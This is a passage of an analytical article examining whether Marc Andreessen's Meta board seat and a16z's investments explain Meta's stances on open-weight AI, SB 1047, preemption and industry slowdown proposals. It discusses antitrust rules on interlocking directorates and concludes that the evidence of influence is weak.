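David Berger, a lawyer who advises Silicon Valley companies, offered a different defence. He said a company often invites an investor onto its board because he knows what is going on across the industry, and it has to decide whether this knowledge is worth the risk that he will misuse what he learns as a director. He added that California's technology companies have long benefited from ideas moving between firms. This is a reasonable argument for having an investor on the board, but a weaker one for shareholders accepting the risk without knowing which rivals he has backed.

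None of this establishes that Andreessen has passed Meta's plans to another company or slanted his advice to help one. It is also unclear which policy on open models a16z's stakes would lead him to favor. Its investment in OpenAI would gain if Meta stopped giving competing models away, but many of its smaller companies would lose free models they use. Because an a16z interest could explain a change in Meta's policy in either direction, the stakes alone are poor evidence of influence.

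### Section 8 and the Justice Department inquiry

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law passed in 1914, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and small overlaps in sales. The concern is that a shared director could help rivals coordinate or pass secrets between them. The usual remedy is for the director to leave one of the boards.

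Owning shares in a competitor does not by itself break this rule. Andreessen can sit on Meta's board while a16z owns part of OpenAI, provided he is not also a director or officer of OpenAI. Meyer also said such ties were legal because Section 8 applies only when both companies are publicly traded. That appears to be wrong, since the wording Stan quoted covers "any two corporations" and the Justice Department is now looking at a privately held company.

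That company is Databricks, which helps businesses organise and analyse data. In August 2026 Sisco and Mascarenhas reported that the department had spent nearly a year examining whether a16z's partners improperly sit on the boards of competing AI companies. Ben Horowitz is a director of Databricks, and another partner, Martin Casado, is a director of Fivetran, which does similar work. The people who described the inquiry did not name Meta among the companies involved and said the inquiry could end without action.

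No single person sits on both boards, so the department would have to argue for a broader reading of the law, in which a16z itself holds the two seats through its partners. Section 8 applies to firms as well as individuals, and a few courts have agreed, but a16z could still contest the point.

If the government won on that theory, Andreessen's seat at Meta could become a problem whenever another a16z partner sat on a competitor's board. The case would depend on whether the two companies compete and who sits on their boards. The government would not need to show that Andreessen had influenced any of Meta's decisions, including those about AI policy.

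## How far a16z and Meta have acted alike on AI policy

Since 2023, a16z and Meta have taken the same side in most public arguments over AI regulation, especially in defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their actions have differed more. In 2026, Meta stopped publishing the weights of its strongest models, while a16z kept campaigning for open-weight models.

### Two cases for open models

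In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wrote that big AI companies should be free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but should not be allowed to use false claims about AI's dangers to win government protection from competitors (Andreessen, 2023). He thought the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI. He also wanted open-source AI to spread without barriers, according to The Decoder's summary of the essay, *Will AI save the world?*

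A year later the firm gave this position a political name, "Little Tech", its term for start-ups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups. Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, named large companies as the opponent in an opinion piece, *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*. The argument suits a16z because its start-ups rely on free models.

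Meta released the first Llama to researchers in February 2023 and Llama 2 to both researchers and businesses that July. Fortune (2024) described releasing Llama 2 as Zuckerberg's decision and a turning point for the company. The Llama 3 models, released in April and July 2024, had mostly caught up with closed rivals, and the largest matched or beat them on several benchmarks.

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for this policy in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. His "major reason" was Apple, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'*. Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose makers set the rules for apps, and he did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way. If Llama became the industry standard, no rival could dictate terms to Meta. He said Llama could become the standard only if its models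 were open "generation after generation".

So a16z wanted start-ups to have cheap models, and Meta wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's. Either motive is enough to explain support for open weights. Meta would have less reason to publish weights if it could avoid that reliance another way, for example by building a leading model and keeping it closed. a16z's start-ups would still want open weights as much as before.

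The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also objected to Llama's licence restrictions. It wrote in July 2023 that Llama 2 did not meet the definition.

The timing gives little support to the idea that Andreessen's essay changed Meta's policy. The essay came out about six weeks before Llama 2, but Meta had a habit of publishing its AI work well before he campaigned for it. It had already shared the first Llama, and Facebook had been giving away PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, since 2017. Andreessen was a director throughout that period, so he may have offered the same advice privately much earlier.

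### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was the first big test of the two companies' positions on a specific law. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if failures led to catastrophic harm.

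Meta and a16z both opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Meta objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for what others did with a model after its release, which would discourage them from publishing weights. It also argued that AI safety should be regulated by federal law. a16z argued that the state should punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating the models, and that the bill would hurt start-ups and open-source developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

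SB 1047 is close to an example of a bill that would burden Meta and spare a16z's companies. Hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on training one model, but Meta could. Its largest Llama 3.1 model had used only about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, below the bill's computing threshold, but later models were likely to exceed it. Because the bill appeared to fall on Big Tech, a16z's opposition to it might look like a favour to Meta.

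But a16z had its own reasons to oppose the bill. If the bill had made Meta stop publishing weights, start-ups would have lost a source of free models. a16z had also invested in OpenAI, which was large enough to be covered by the bill and opposed it too. Google also objected, and Andreessen is not on its board. Lawmakers had amended the bill to address some of the complaints, for instance by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but a16z and Meta still wanted it stopped. That is consistent with a shared dislike of regulating models at all, but so much of the industry felt the same way that it would be hard to trace this dislike to Meta's boardroom.

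### State laws and campaign money

After SB 1047, the debate moved to federal preemption, a national rule that overrides state AI laws. a16z has pressed for a single national law on how companies develop AI, and would leave states to police harmful uses. Meta has also complained about a growing patchwork of state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

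Preemption would help both companies, but probably for different reasons. It would spare a16z's start-ups compliance costs that are hardest for small firms to bear. Meta can afford those costs, but it has more products and users in every state, so it faces more rules and larger penalties.

a16z and Meta then both put money into elections, through separate organisations. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding backers of a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The group started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

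Meta was not among those founding backers. It announced its own committee for California elections the same month, and in September it added a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, which concentrated on state races. Meta said the national committee would support candidates who favoured American AI development and parental control over how children use technology. The support for parental control reflects a problem particular to Meta, which faces lawsuits and proposed laws over its apps' effects on teenagers.

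a16z and Meta chose to keep their political money in separate super PACs. Pooling it would have been easy if Andreessen's seat had turned the two companies into a single political operation. Super PACs are allowed to talk to one another, so the two could still pursue a common plan, but Meta evidently wanted control over its own candidates and message. a16z chose as its partner the president of OpenAI, one of Meta's main rivals.

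### The open-weights letter of 2026

On 24 July 2026, Andreessen Horowitz and Meta were among 25 organisations that signed the first version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), along with Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Mozilla and Mistral. The signers asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared training data and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

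a16z could find its own argument in the text's point that start-ups can build on advanced models without training one or paying top prices for every task. Meta could find its own in the point that customers want to avoid being "locked into a single provider", which resembles Zuckerberg's complaint about Apple. The signers conceded that open weights carry risks, but argued that closed models can also fail or leak, that defenders against cyberattacks need comparable tools, and that outside researchers can find flaws in models they can inspect.

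They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. This matters to small companies that want to make cheaper models from expensive ones. The subject was sensitive because Trump administration officials had accused Chinese companies of copying American models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The administration was then debating how to respond to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to keep the government from banning or limiting open weights.

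The joint letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* is weak evidence of coordination between a16z and Meta. Willison reported that Microsoft had shepherded it, and the list of signers grew quickly. He counted 235 companies by early August, and the longer version includes Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models. DoorDash and Dropbox, whose chief executives sit on Meta's board, also signed, as did Coinbase, where Andreessen is a director, and Cognition, in which a16z has invested. With so many signers, connections of this kind were bound to turn up.

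Anthropic had not signed when Axios published its report. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that highly capable open models become harder to control because the developer cannot revoke or update them. Axios suggested that a company's source of income helps predict its view, because chipmakers such as Nvidia gain from every additional model, while companies that sell access to closed models have more to lose. The theory fits Nvidia and Anthropic well but OpenAI and Google less well, unless the latter two saw signing as an easy way to show support for a popular cause.

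The same suspicion applies to Meta, whose best model was closed when it signed.

### Meta keeps its best models

Zuckerberg began to qualify his commitment to openness a year before the letter. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He cited the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

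In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from an expensive new research group under Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the closed release as a move away from Meta's open-source strategy. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

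Meta kept that promise within months. In August it released Glimmer, which is derived from Muse Spark and has 30 billion parameters, or weights. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) called it open source, and this time the label was fair, because Meta used Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use.

Meta followed with a much larger release on 15 October, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta designed it for programming and long autonomous tasks. Meta gave it extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. Meta's own licence limits commercial use, though many developers can use the model for free.

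Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and meant to keep it closed. Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. He also said he expected open-source AI to dominate the industry and wanted its centre to stay in the United States.

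| Release | Date | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Yes, under Meta's licence |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | April and July 2024 | Yes, under Meta's licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | No |
| Glimmer | August 2026 | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | No |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Yes, under Meta's licence |

Meta's current policy is to sell its best model or use it itself, and to give away a less capable one. This differs from Zuckerberg's position in 2024, when Meta's best model, the largest Llama, was free to download.

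Meta's move to a closed model counts against the strongest version of the influence theory. Andreessen had publicly argued for the free spread of open models, he sat on the board throughout, and he belongs to its committee on risk and strategy. If his advice had decided Meta's policy, the company would presumably have kept publishing its best work. Commercial reasons explain the change more easily. Llama had received what Ars Technica called a "middling" reaction, and Meta had spent billions of dollars rebuilding its research staff, so it had more to lose by giving the results away. Investors seemed content, since Meta's shares rose 6% when it announced the closed model.

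A weaker version of the claim is still possible. Andreessen may have argued for keeping some releases open and been satisfied with Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, which give a16z's start-ups most of what they need. He may also have had no objection to closed models, since a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Regulation may also have motivated the open releases. Kitson pointed out that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. Glimmer probably fits that exemption better than Muse Spark Open, which is larger and has commercial restrictions.

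### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies and governments coordinate to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*), but Zuckerberg did not.

Zuckerberg argued that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if it fails. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he gave the example of Meta, which he said had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it secure without first asking competitors to do the same. He also urged companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

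Zuckerberg's appeal to liability is slightly at odds with Meta's record, because Meta objected to SB 1047 partly on the grounds that it would hold developers responsible for harm done with their models. He could reply that he meant existing liability. His advice about computing power also fits Meta's own business, which has billions of users to serve.

Zuckerberg's position is close to that of Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that he wanted the big AI companies to build as fast as they could. But it is equally close to that of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, compared the two men and quoted Huang's view that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Huang also told reporters that the industry needed no new laws. Zuckerberg could therefore have reached his view without Andreessen's influence, and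 a company trying to catch up with its rivals has an obvious reason to dislike a coordinated pause.

a16z's investments pointed less clearly in that direction. It has backed both OpenAI and SpaceX, whose leaders supported a slowdown that Meta rejected. Zuckerberg's answer therefore put Meta at odds with two companies in which Andreessen's firm has a financial interest. At the least, a16z's stakes did not bring Meta into line with them.

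### The charge of inconsistency

Critics have cited Andreessen's Meta seat mainly to question his claim to speak for small companies. In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Mike Masnick (2026) wrote that the Little Tech campaign "always rang hollow" because Andreessen had spent years on the board of Meta, which Masnick considers the company most hostile to small technology firms. Masnick edits the technology policy blog Techdirt and is a harsh critic of both a16z founders.

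The best reply to the charge on open weights is that start-ups and Meta wanted the same thing, at least while Meta was giving away its best models. The charge is stronger on other issues. For instance, small companies may want stricter antitrust enforcement against Meta, while a16z has made money by selling start-ups to Meta. But Masnick's point is about whether Andreessen is a credible advocate, so it would hold even if Andreessen had never influenced a decision at Meta.

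Masnick also complains about Andreessen's access to the government. In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz described a three-hour dinner with Donald Trump, then a candidate, at which they discussed AI and "confirmed" his plan to repeal President Biden's executive order on it. Horowitz said the government should regulate AI when actual problems appear instead of trying to anticipate them. Andreessen could therefore reach the future president without going through Meta, and he had a reason to do so for his own firm.

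Two years later, the Trump administration was itself restricting AI models. Masnick wrote that it had forced Anthropic to switch off two models and made OpenAI limit the release of another. He also cited reports that officials were furious with Meta, the only American frontier developer that refused to let them vet its models before release. Andreessen and Horowitz, he wrote, had stayed silent.

Meta could have used a well-connected director's public support in this dispute, but according to Masnick it got none. The silence is weak evidence, since Andreessen may have preferred to lobby in private, and a16z signed the open-weights letter less than a month later. But the signers defended open models in general and did not mention government review before release, which was the subject of Meta's dispute with the administration.

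Nothing in these public explanations shows that Andreessen took part in a Meta decision about Llama or lobbying. Zuckerberg defended the release of Llama 2 in his own name, and he and Wang explained why Meta would hold back its most advanced models. Andreessen's published arguments show what he would probably have advised if either had asked.
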